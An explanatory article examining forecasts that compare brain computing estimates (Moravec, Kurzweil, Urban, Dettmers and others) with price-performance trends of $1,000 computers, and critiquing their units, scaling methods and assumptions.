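# Extrapolating computing-power milestones to brain-scale hardware

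## The comparison and the units it uses

Brain-scale hardware is computing equipment that performs about as many elementary operations per second as a human brain, according to some estimate of the brain's rate. Since the 1970s, a few forecasters have treated its arrival as a landmark for artificial intelligence. Using much the same method, they estimate the brain's operations per second, plot how many operations per second a fixed sum of money buys each year, and extend the plot until it reaches their estimate for the brain.

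Tim Urban (2015) published a widely read version of the comparison in *The AI Revolution* on the blog Wait But Why on 22 January 2015. The essay's hardware passage also circulated separately as *#4 The Road From ANI to AGI* (2015). In it, Urban put $1,000 computers at about a trillionth of "human level" in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015. At that pace, an affordable computer would rival the brain's power by 2025.

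| Year | Fraction of human level | Calculations per second for $1,000, if the brain performs 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | a trillionth (10^-12) | 10^4 (ten thousand) |
| 1995 | a billionth (10^-9) | 10^7 (ten million) |
| 2005 | a millionth (10^-6) | 10^10 (ten billion) |
| 2015 | a thousandth (10^-3) | 10^13 (ten trillion) |
| 2025 | one | 10^16 (ten quadrillion) |

Urban directly gives only two of the numbers in the right-hand column: ten trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2015, and ten quadrillion for the brain. The others come from multiplying each fraction by 10^16. Urban named no machines for 1985, 1995 or 2005, so the series would have to be checked separately against real computers of those years. The 2025 row was a forecast.

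The table uses four inputs. The brain estimate is the denominator of every fraction, so if the true figure is ten times lower, each machine's fraction of human level is ten times higher. Urban took the estimate of 10^16 from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who scaled up from estimates for single brain regions.

The number at the top is price-performance, the computing speed that a given sum buys. There is an economic argument for setting that sum at $1,000. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reasoned that nobody would tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. A humanlike machine would pay for itself only if it were cheaper than a person, and he suggested that the price of its "brain" would have to fall to about $1,000. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thought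 this far too strict, because a computer that lasts three years and does the work of someone paid $50 an hour should be worth around $1 million. This disagreement matters because a budget a thousand times larger moves the comparison by a whole row of the table. If ten trillion calculations per second cost $1,000 in 2015, a million dollars already bought ten quadrillion.

The table extends the series by assuming that the computing power of a $1,000 machine grows a thousandfold every ten years, which means doubling about once a year (2^10 is 1,024). A chart of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) shows power per unit of cost rising a thousandfold every twenty years at first and reaching the same rate as the table, a thousandfold every ten years, by the end.

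The last input is the assumption that matching the brain's computing power matters for matching its intelligence. Urban said this "definitely needs to happen" before a computer can be as smart as a person across the board, which is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Without some link like this, the table would still show falling prices, but its bottom row would have no special significance.

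### Powers of ten, calculations, instructions and FLOP/s

Powers of ten are a shorthand for large numbers. 10^3 is a thousand, 10^6 a million, 10^9 a billion, 10^12 a trillion, 10^15 a quadrillion and 10^16 ten quadrillion. A negative exponent gives a fraction, so 10^-3 is a thousandth. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them, so the calculation for 2015 is 10^13 ÷ 10^16 = 10^-3. Each step in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The notation can make big gaps look small. For example, 10^14 and 10^16 differ by a factor of a hundred.

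Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps). For a machine, one calculation is roughly one step of arithmetic or logic. A brain has no such steps to count, so its cps figure is an estimate of how many machine steps per second would be enough to do the same work. The estimate depends on how much of the brain's activity the machine has to reproduce. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives about 10^16 cps to simulate what every brain region does, and about 10^19 cps to simulate the important behaviour of every neuron and every connection. Urban's series uses the lower figure. The higher one would put the $1,000 computer of 2015 at a millionth of human level instead of a thousandth.

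An older unit is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single command to a processor, such as to add two numbers, fetch one from memory or jump to another part of the program. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil recalls that the most powerful computer in New England in 1968, an IBM 360 Model 91, ran at one MIPS and rented for $1,000 an hour. Moravec rates the human brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

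Authors in this field use instructions per second and calculations per second interchangeably. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec defines MIPS as "million instructions, or calculations, per second". In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil plots 49 historical machines in instructions per second for $1,000 in inflation-adjusted dollars, then states the brain's power in calculations per second. Neither author offers a conversion.

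The usual modern measure is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Floating-point numbers have a fractional part, like 3.14 or 0.002, and scientific computing and AI consist largely of adding and multiplying them. An instruction need not be an operation of this kind, so MIPS and FLOP/s do not line up exactly. Grace uses a rule of thumb that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted to real computers in 2008:

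millions of FLOP/s ≈ 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

This conversion gives 2.3 million FLOP/s for a one-MIPS machine and 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for Moravec's brain estimate of 10^8 MIPS, about a third of the number of instructions per second. Grace found this close enough to work with, since a factor of ten in price-performance then corresponded to only about four years of progress. Grace also treated Kurzweil's 10^16 cps as roughly 10^16 FLOP/s. The brain estimates differ by factors of a hundred or a thousand, so a factor of three between units matters little.

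A computer's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits (binary digits) it uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen decimal digits and a 16-bit number three or four. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data, so the same chip completes more operations per second at low precision. Graphics chips, first designed for computer games, suit AI because AI models need massive numbers of "parallel, low-precision calculations", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview on an Australian National University site. A chip therefore has several FLOP/s ratings, one for each precision, and a figure given without its precision is ambiguous. The unit cps doesn't specify precision, and nobody knows what precision a brain's "calculations" would have.

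### Operations and ability

"A thousandth of human level" refers to operations per second. No machine in 2015 had a thousandth of a person's ability. Urban was also comparing speed when he wrote that $1,000 computers were "now beating the mouse brain", and nobody had a program that could make a desktop computer do what a mouse does.

A computer can outperform people at a task with much less computing power than the brain is estimated to have. Moravec rated the brain as a whole at 10^14 instructions per second, but put a person's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. The $1,000 computer of 1985, with its implied 10^4 calculations per second, was therefore more than ten thousand times faster than a person at arithmetic, though far below his figure for the whole brain. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry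 Kasparov in 1997 using special-purpose chips that processed moves at a speed Moravec equated with a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain.

Moravec counted the match as support for his estimate, supposing that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth. He had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so the support is thin. His better argument for linking speed to ability came from thirty years of computer vision. At 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line. At 10 MIPS they could follow complex patches of grey, at 100 they could follow roads, and 1,000 looked adequate for a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings. In each case, faster hardware could run a skill in real time that slower hardware could not. The brain estimate therefore gives the speed a computer would need if it also had, in Moravec's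 phrase, "very efficient programs" for everything a brain does.

### From Moravec to Urban

The comparison dates from the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls working on stereoscopic vision at the time with a mainframe far too slow for the job. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. The computers available to AI researchers ran at 10^6, and his colleagues thought the estimate horribly pessimistic.

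For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled up to 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. His earlier versions had called for a project costing billions, then for multimillion-dollar computers, but he now predicted humanlike performance on "ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years" (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*). A decade later, in *Robot* and its accompanying paper, he scaled by volume instead of by number of neurons, which raised the brain estimate to 10^14 operations per second, and he lowered the price to $1,000. The 1998 paper already has the main parts of Urban's comparison: a brain estimate and a chart of computing power per $1,000 rising across the twentieth century.

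Kurzweil used the same measure but a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* put it at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 put it at 10^16. The later book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, defines the vertical axis as "calculations per second for $1,000" and projects that this quantity will reach the human brain's level around 2023. Urban adopted Kurzweil's brain estimate, measure and graph, and restated the curve as fractions of human level at ten-year intervals.

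Between 1988 and 2005, the brain estimate in this tradition rose a thousandfold, from 10^13 to 10^16. Urban's table shows machines improving by the same factor in a decade. The $1,000 computer of 2015, at 10^13, would have been at human level by Moravec's first retina-based estimate and at a tenth of human level by his second. It is at a thousandth only by Kurzweil's estimate.

### Whether the milestone is necessary

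Kurzweil and Urban both held that intelligence requires more than fast hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's book as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". Urban wrote that raw power alone does not make a computer generally intelligent, then discussed how to make it smart.

Within four months, Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, objected to the word "necessary". In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), he agreed with most of what Urban had written and expected that computers would probably pass the brain in raw power before anyone knew how to build AGI. But he argued that matching the brain's computing capacity "isn't conceptually necessary", because an AGI need not share the brain's design, just as a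 plane is not built much like a bird. He called evolution "a very dumb designer" and thought a more efficient design might surpass people in every relevant domain with much less computing power than the brain uses.

Muehlhauser concluded from this that the more computing power is available, the less efficient the design has to be. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, a design a hundred times as efficient would need 10^14, which falls between the 2015 and 2025 rows of Urban's table, while a design a hundred times less efficient would need 10^18, well past the end of the table. The comparison of planes and birds cannot show which of these is closer to the truth. It does show that the requirement could be above or below 10^16, so an AGI would not necessarily need the computing power in the table's bottom row.

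The milestone can still help predict when human-level AI will arrive, even if it doesn't determine the timing. A month before Muehlhauser's reply, Grace described two extremes. The brain may run on easy algorithmic ideas, in which case human-level AI should follow soon after somebody assembles enough hardware and makes a modest effort at the software. Or it may depend on "big algorithmic secrets", which no realistic amount of hardware could replace. Grace thought most possibilities lie between the two, with hardware and software each helping somewhat, and concluded that the arrival of human-level hardware was "a disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI to appear.

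## Estimating the brain by scaling up from a small part

Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the brain's computing power from a small part of it. They took a region whose job a computer program could already do, counted the operations per second the program needed, and multiplied by how many times larger the whole brain is than that region. The result is a functional estimate. It requires no knowledge of how the region's neurons do their job, but it assumes that the program does the same job as the region and that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size.

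### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec chose the retina because biologists understood it unusually well and he had spent decades writing vision programs for robots. The retina is a sheet of tissue half a millimetre thick, with about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each of the nerve's roughly one million fibres signals differences in light, over space or time, within one small patch of the image. Moravec counted each signal as one detection of an edge or a movement, a task his programs could also perform on video.

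The calculation has two lines:

- 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second × 100 instructions each = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina.
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume divided by the retina's) = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the brain.

The hundred instructions per detection came from robot vision, and the factor of 100,000 from a brain volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres. Ten times a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images. Joseph Carlsmith, in his 2020 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that Moravec acknowledged that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using that rate instead of ten would multiply the result by five.

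Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of its 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

### The checks from chess and memory

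Moravec worked out Deep Blue's speed from the 200 million chess positions it examined each second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would take 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS.

Almost any brain estimate would have passed this test, because Moravec had only supposed that Kasparov's efficiency at chess was a thirtieth. If the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, his efficiency was about a third, and if it performs 10^16, about one three-thousandth. By Moravec's own figures, a person's efficiency at general calculation is under a hundred-trillionth, so efficiency varies enormously between tasks. The chess figure also depends on Deep Blue's method, since a more selective program might have played as well while examining far fewer positions. The match counts against brain estimates well below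 3 × 10^12 operations per second only if brains can't play chess with less computation than Deep Blue used.

Carlsmith objected more generally to such comparisons because evolution did not optimise the brain for board games. He thought recognising objects such as food and predators was a better test of the brain's computing potential.

Moravec also checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS against the brain's memory. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which matches the estimate. But one byte per synapse was an assumption. Kurzweil later allowed 10,000 bits for each connection, which makes the brain's memory more than a thousand times larger, so it no longer matches.

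### Kurzweil's three estimates and his choice of 10^16

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, set Moravec's calculation beside two others.

| Region | What the program did | Calculations per second | Multiplied up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Detected edges and motion | 10^9 | Weight (75,000 times) | 10^14 |
| Hearing regions | Located sounds | 10^11 | Share of neurons (0.1 percent) | 10^14 |
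| Part of the cerebellum | Simulated 10,000 neurons | 10^8 | Number of neurons (10^11 in the brain) | 10^15 |

Kurzweil kept Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina but scaled it up by weight. He counted only the fifth of the retina's depth that processes images, and estimated that the neurons there weigh 0.02 grams. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second, or 10^14 after rounding.

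The hearing estimate came from Lloyd Watts, who wrote software that reproduces the work of several auditory regions. People locate sounds partly by the tiny difference between their arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil wrote that the regions doing this work contain "at least 0.1 percent" of the brain's neurons, and he multiplied by a thousand to get 10^14 for the whole brain. If the regions contained 1 percent of the neurons, the same calculation would give 10^13.

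The last estimate used a simulation of the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues at the University of Texas simulated more than 10,000 of its neurons and 300,000 synapses, then ran a standard learning experiment on the simulation. In the human version, a tone accompanies a puff of air to the eyelid, and after 100 to 200 trials the person blinks at the tone alone. After the researchers tuned its parameters, the simulation matched results from people and animals reasonably well. It needed about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, and Kurzweil multiplied this by 10^11 neurons. Unlike Watts's software, the Texas program modelled individual cells, so this estimate scaled up a simulation of neurons to the whole brain.

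The three results run from 10^14 to 10^15. Kurzweil then adopted "a more conservative figure of 10^16", explaining that the effort to work out how the brain functions was still at an early stage. He did not derive 10^16 from any of the three calculations. It is ten times the highest result and a hundred times the other two. "Conservative" here means allowing for a brain that is harder to match, which pushes the forecast later. (For copying a particular person's mind, he gave a much higher figure, 10^19.)

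The denominator of Urban's milestone series therefore includes a safety margin of a factor of 10 to 100. This is a reasonable precaution in a forecast, but it makes "a thousandth of human level" look more like a measurement than it is. Without the margin, the $1,000 computer of 2015 would have been at a hundredth to a tenth of human level. The margin also determines whether brain-scale machines already existed when Kurzweil's book came out. IBM was then building Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer with a projected speed of 3.6 × 10^14 calculations per second, which was more than three times Kurzweil's lower estimates and about a twenty-eighth of the figure he adopted.

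Kurzweil thought the precise number mattered little. He expected computing to improve so quickly that even if he had underestimated the brain's computing power a thousandfold, his forecast would be only about eight years too early.

### Whether the retina is a fair sample

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith cites neuroscientists' findings that it also compensates for its own delay in processing moving objects, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day, and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS omits these functions, so it is an incomplete estimate of the retina's computation.

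It is harder to say how much Moravec's estimate leaves out. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that ganglion cells send in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith used two of these networks to estimate that each ganglion cell requires roughly 10^7 or 10^8 FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's 1,000 calculations per second. For a million cells, the retina alone would require 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, while Moravec estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the entire brain. Scaling up from the two networks in various ways gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

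Carlsmith gave these high figures little weight, for good reasons. The researchers had not tried to find the smallest network that would work, and reproducing the exact timing of a cell's signals may take much more computing than extracting the useful information from an image. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^10 FLOP/s to sort ten images a second into a thousand categories, with roughly human accuracy on a standard test. One of the retina networks would need about twice that to predict the output of 2,500 cells responding to much smaller images. The classifier doesn't do everything a retina does, but it must do some of the same edge detection and much else. The retina could still need far more than Moravec's 10^9, because his figure covers only two of its functions.

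The retina also changes less with experience than most of the brain, has fewer connections, and passes signals mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) has a great deal of feedback. If learning and feedback take a lot of computation, scaling up from the retina gives too low an estimate. Moravec argued that the estimate could instead be too high, because vision is so important to survival that the retina may have evolved to do more computation than average brain tissue.

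Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith in an interview that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits, and was sympathetic to scaling up from it. Stephen Baccus answered "maybe" when Carlsmith asked whether neurons in the retina and the cortex would need similar amounts of computing. Their views make the retina a defensible starting point, but they can't establish that each part of the brain needs computing in proportion to its size.

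### Volume, weight or number of neurons

Even if the retina is typical, "size" could mean several things. Moravec's own paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons therefore means multiplying by 1,000 instead of 100,000:

10^9 × 1,000 = 10^12 instructions per second.

This is a hundredth of his volume-based estimate. On this estimate, the $1,000 computer of 2015, at 10^13, was already ten times as powerful as a brain.

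Open Philanthropy's review compares five ways of scaling up the same 1,000 MIPS:

| Measure of size | Brain divided by retina | Whole-brain estimate, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |

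The ranges for weight and volume are wide because sources disagree about the size of the retina. Moravec put its weight at 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, twenty times as much. Much of the gap comes from area, which Moravec put at less than one square centimetre and Sarpeshkar at 25. The range for neurons depends on whether the count includes the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the total.

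In 1998, Moravec and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg debated whether to scale up from the retina by neuron count or by volume. Sandberg preferred to count neurons, because the retina and the rest of the brain are built too differently to compare by volume. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. He argued that evolution should have maximised computing per unit of volume, since it could make two small neurons with the same energy and materials as one large one. A large neuron with 10,000 synapses might compute as much as fifty small ones.

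Moravec was right that neurons vary too much to serve as a standard unit. The cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 percent of its mass. Scaling by neuron count would give the rest of the brain a quarter of the cerebellum's computing power, while scaling by mass would give it nine times the cerebellum's. But his argument doesn't clearly favour volume either. If energy limits the brain, energy use should be at least as good a measure, and scaling by it gives 4 × 10^12, a twenty-fifth of his published estimate. Counting synapses supports a figure of 10^14 or more.

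### Whether the estimates confirm each other

Kurzweil did not want to rely on any single calculation, and he argued that the agreement between different methods "corroborates the approach". This argument has some merit, because the estimates concern different regions and come from programs that different people wrote for different purposes. The results differ by a factor of ten, whereas they might have differed by a factor of a million if scaling up were worthless.

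But the agreement depends partly on inconsistent scaling. Kurzweil scaled the retina by weight and the other two regions by neurons. Scaling all three by neurons, with Moravec's count for the retina, gives 10^12, 10^14 and 10^15 calculations per second, a thousandfold spread. The cerebellum result also depends on whether it is scaled by neurons or synapses. The Texas simulation had about 30 synapses per neuron, while Kurzweil's average for the brain was 1,000. The simulation used about 330 calculations per second per synapse, and multiplying that by his 10^14 synapses gives 3 × 10^16 for the brain, above even his cautious figure.

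Choosing a different program can also lower the estimate. In 2019 Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, made similar estimates using newer AI systems. Carlsmith listed them without checking them. Drexler took a speech recogniser that needed 10^9 FLOP/s, assigned its task to at least 0.1 percent of the brain, and arrived at about 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Kurzweil had used the same percentage for another hearing task, locating sounds, and reached 10^14 FLOP/s. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from how much computing power the two programs needed.

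Two of the three estimates Kurzweil used came from people he had business ties with. He disclosed in his notes that he was an investor in and director of Moravec's robotics company, Seegrid, and an adviser to Watts's company, Audience. These ties don't make either man's figures wrong, but Kurzweil did not describe a systematic search for other estimates. All three estimates also assume that computing needs grow in proportion to weight or neuron count, so their agreement can't test that assumption. If it is wrong for the cortex, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

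### Insect and mouse labels

The same scaling produces the animal names on charts of computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated animals and machines by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, so at his figure of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, its rating is 10^8 instructions per second, or 100 MIPS. He gave the same rating to Navlab, a self-driving van with a 100-MIPS computer.

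Kurzweil's figures imply a higher rate. Dividing 10^16 calculations per second by 10^11 neurons gives 10^5 per neuron. At that rate, an insect brain with 100,000 neurons needs 10^10 calculations per second, and a mouse brain with about 70 million needs 7 × 10^12. These numbers closely fit Urban's series, in which a $1,000 computer performs 10^10 calculations per second in 2005 and 10^13 in 2015, when Urban described it as beating the mouse brain. The match with the mouse is not separate evidence for the series, because the mouse figure comes from the same estimate of the human brain, scaled by neuron count.

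Readers could easily take the labels as claims about ability. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a short notice of Kurzweil's book, said that a $1,000 PC already had enough power "to emulate the brain of an insect", and that a further increase of about a billionfold, in about 20 years, would bring it to human level. Doubling every year for 20 years gives a factor of only a million, as in Urban's table.

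In *Singularity missed*, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski (2024) accepted the chart's curve for computers but objected to its animal labels. He complained that people who use the chart seldom ask whether brains belong on it at all, and assume that correcting the labels would change the forecast by only a year or two. Starting from the insect label, he concluded that the chart was already "off by at least 23 years". On this reading, $1,000 machines should have shown an insect's capabilities by about 2001 but still had not by 2024. Moravec had credited personal computers with more than 100 MIPS, his rating for a housefly, a few years before 2001.

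The best reply is that the labels refer to hardware. Moravec defined them by how large a computer would have to be, given the right program, and Kurzweil expected the software for human intelligence to arrive about a decade after the hardware. A missing insect program could mean that computers are too slow, but it could also mean that nobody knows how to write the program or has had much reason to try. Moravec could also point out that programs began reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country in the 1990s, when AI researchers' machines passed 10 and then 100 MIPS. Their computers had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because budgets fell as fast as prices.

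This reply answers the objection about a 23-year delay, but it makes the labels hard to test. If a computer can be at insect level without doing anything an insect does, observing what computers do can't show that the label is misplaced. A test would require building a machine with a fly's full range of behaviour and measuring how much computing power it used. Navlab isn't enough, because following a road is only one skill, and a fly also has to fly, feed and find a mate.

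Piekniewski was right that the labels could be wrong by more than a year or two. Moravec called 1 MIPS "insect brainpower" but rated the housefly at 100 MIPS. Kurzweil's rate per neuron gives the same housefly the equivalent of 10,000 MIPS. If computing power doubles every year, going from 1 to 10,000 MIPS takes about 13 years.

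## Estimating the brain by counting neurons, synapses and spikes

Mechanistic estimates start from the brain's parts instead of the jobs it does. Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses that run down a fibre and release chemicals at the synapses along it. The usual method treats the arrival of a spike at a synapse as the basic event in the brain's computing. It counts these events and gives each one a cost:

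operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per event

This method doesn't scale up from one region, so it doesn't depend on the retina being typical of the brain. But the last number, how many machine operations would replace a synapse, is much harder to get than the others. Biologists can't measure it directly, as they can the number of neurons and spikes.

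### Kurzweil's count

When Kurzweil worked through this formula in 2005, he assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each. He gave each connection a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows up to 200 signals a second:

- 10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 synaptic events per second, which he rounded to 10^16.
- 10^16 × 10^3 calculations per event = 10^19 calculations per second.

The thousand calculations per event came from computer models of single neurons. Kurzweil thought a simulation would need that many to capture the complex interactions in a neuron's dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of its signals.

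Kurzweil's earlier essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, used the same numbers of neurons and connections and the same rate, but counted each event as one computation. That gives 2 × 10^16 computations per second, the figure in his 1999 book. The 2005 version counted a thousand times as many computations per event.

Kurzweil described 10^19 as an upper bound, so it makes sense to assume that every connection works as fast as it can. But his figure for connections was low. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* ("human equivalent processing power") allows up to 10,000 connections per neuron, which would give 2 × 10^20 with Kurzweil's other inputs.

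Foresight Institute's own calculation multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and 100 firings a second to get 10^17 operations a second, counting each event as one operation. It then reduces the answer to 10^16, because all three inputs are maximums and the brain doesn't run at full capacity all the time. Reducing the estimate is reasonable, but the tenfold size of the reduction is a guess.

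### Which input matters most

Neuroscientists now estimate that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, rather than 100 billion. Estimates of the number of synapses vary more. Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*, gives about 100 trillion, while Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, call 1 quadrillion a conservative figure. These totals imply roughly 1,200 and 12,000 synapses per neuron, respectively.

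Of Kurzweil's measurable inputs, the firing rate needs the largest correction. Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second in short bursts, but spikes use a lot of energy and most neurons are silent most of the time. Estimates of the average across the brain are around one spike per second per neuron, and some are as low as a tenth of that.

The table below starts from Kurzweil's inputs, which give 2 × 10^19 before rounding, and changes one at a time.

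| Input | Kurzweil's value | Alternative | Whole-brain estimate with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Spikes per second | 200 | 1 | 10^17 |
| Operations per event | 1,000 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |

The estimate depends most on the number of operations per event, which nobody can measure directly, and hardly at all on the number of neurons, which biologists know best. One operation per event is plausible if an arriving spike only adds a stored number to the neuron's running total, and a thousand if each spike's effect depends on where it lands and what arrived nearby just before.

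Correcting the neuron count and firing rate, but keeping Kurzweil's other inputs, gives 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^3 × 1 × 10^3 = 8.6 × 10^16 operations per second. If each event takes only one operation, the estimate falls to 8.6 × 10^13, close to Moravec's 10^14. The $1,000 computer of 2015, at 10^13, would then have been at about a ninth of human level, compared with one two-millionth by Kurzweil's unrounded count.

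The formula also omits the computation a neuron performs when it combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. Open Philanthropy's review treats these firing decisions separately from the signals crossing synapses. A computer that updates each of 86 billion neurons a thousand times a second, using ten operations each time, would need 8.6 × 10^14 operations per second, ten times the lowest synaptic estimate above. When neurons rarely fire, most of the computation may therefore go into updating neurons that are not firing.

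### How much one neuron computes

The argument that each event takes a lot of computation depends mainly on dendrites. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its excitatory inputs, subtracts its inhibitory ones and fires if the total passes a threshold. In 2021 the neuroscientist David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested how much one kind of real neuron differs from these models.

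Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) describes how researchers measured the size of the artificial neural network needed to imitate a single neuron. They used neuroscientists' detailed equations to calculate how a neuron would respond to thousands of random input patterns, then trained artificial networks to produce the same responses. A neuron that simply adds its inputs and fires needed only one artificial unit between input and output. A pyramidal neuron, a large cell from the fifth layer of the cortex, needed a network of five to eight layers. The version that Nautilus describes had seven layers of 128 units each.

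If every neuron needed its own deep network, a rough calculation suggests the brain would need at least about as much computing as Kurzweil's upper bound. Connecting seven layers of 128 units takes at least 6 × 128 × 128, or about 100,000 multiplications. If the network runs once per millisecond, that's 10^8 multiplications a second for one neuron and 8.6 × 10^18 for 86 billion neurons. This leaves out the network's input connections. It also ignores that each unit uses values from several earlier moments, which could raise the total another ten times or more.

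Most neurons probably need less computation than a pyramidal neuron. About 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only about four dendrites and 15 inputs each. Applying the pyramidal neuron's compute estimate only to the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex lowers the total to 1.6 × 10^18.

The study also doesn't show that seven layers is the minimum. Training finds a network that works, but a better design might be much smaller. The network imitated the neuron's responses to random inputs, and a brain may not depend on every detail of those responses. If it doesn't, a cruder copy could do the same job. But the equations are themselves a simplified model, so a real neuron could be more complicated than the one the network imitated.

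Nautilus presents the result as bad news for anyone hoping to simulate a brain, but it also reports that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the equations it replaced. The same responses can therefore take very different amounts of computing to produce, so the computing needed to solve a neuron's equations is a poor guide to how much its function requires.

### Dettmers's 10^21 and Byrnes's reply

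A few months after Urban's essay, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued on his blog that Kurzweil's estimate was far too low because it relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and treated neurons as little more than switches. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times Urban's figure, and concluded that superhuman AI of the kind Kurzweil predicted was unlikely this century.

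Dettmers's main evidence was the dendritic spike, an electrical discharge that starts in a dendrite and can amplify signals in neighbouring branches. Experiments in 2013 had shown that these spikes help process information. He argued that they make a single neuron similar to a convolutional network, a type of AI system that recognises images by sliding small filters across them. In his model, the branches of the dendrites act as the filters, and each neuron also combines information from five recent moments. His estimate breaks down as follows:

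- 8.6 × 10^10 neurons, each updated 200 times a second
- 10,000 synapses per neuron × 5 moments in time
- 250 dendritic branches per neuron × 5 moments in time

Multiplying these gives 1.075 × 10^21. In terms of the counting formula, Dettmers used ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil and 6,250 operations per event instead of 1,000, but kept the maximum firing rate.

He called the result a lower bound because it left out a lot of biology, including how neurons adjust which genes they use, how proteins inside them react to incoming signals, and how other brain cells called glia help process information. His estimate also left out learning, since nobody knew how the brain does it.

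Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, disputed Dettmers's multiplication of synapses by branches in 2021. The formula counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, but in most pairings the synapse isn't on that branch or even on the same dendrite. Byrnes thought a program could process each synapse once, then combine the results branch by branch. The number of operations would then depend on the sum of synapses and branches instead of their product.

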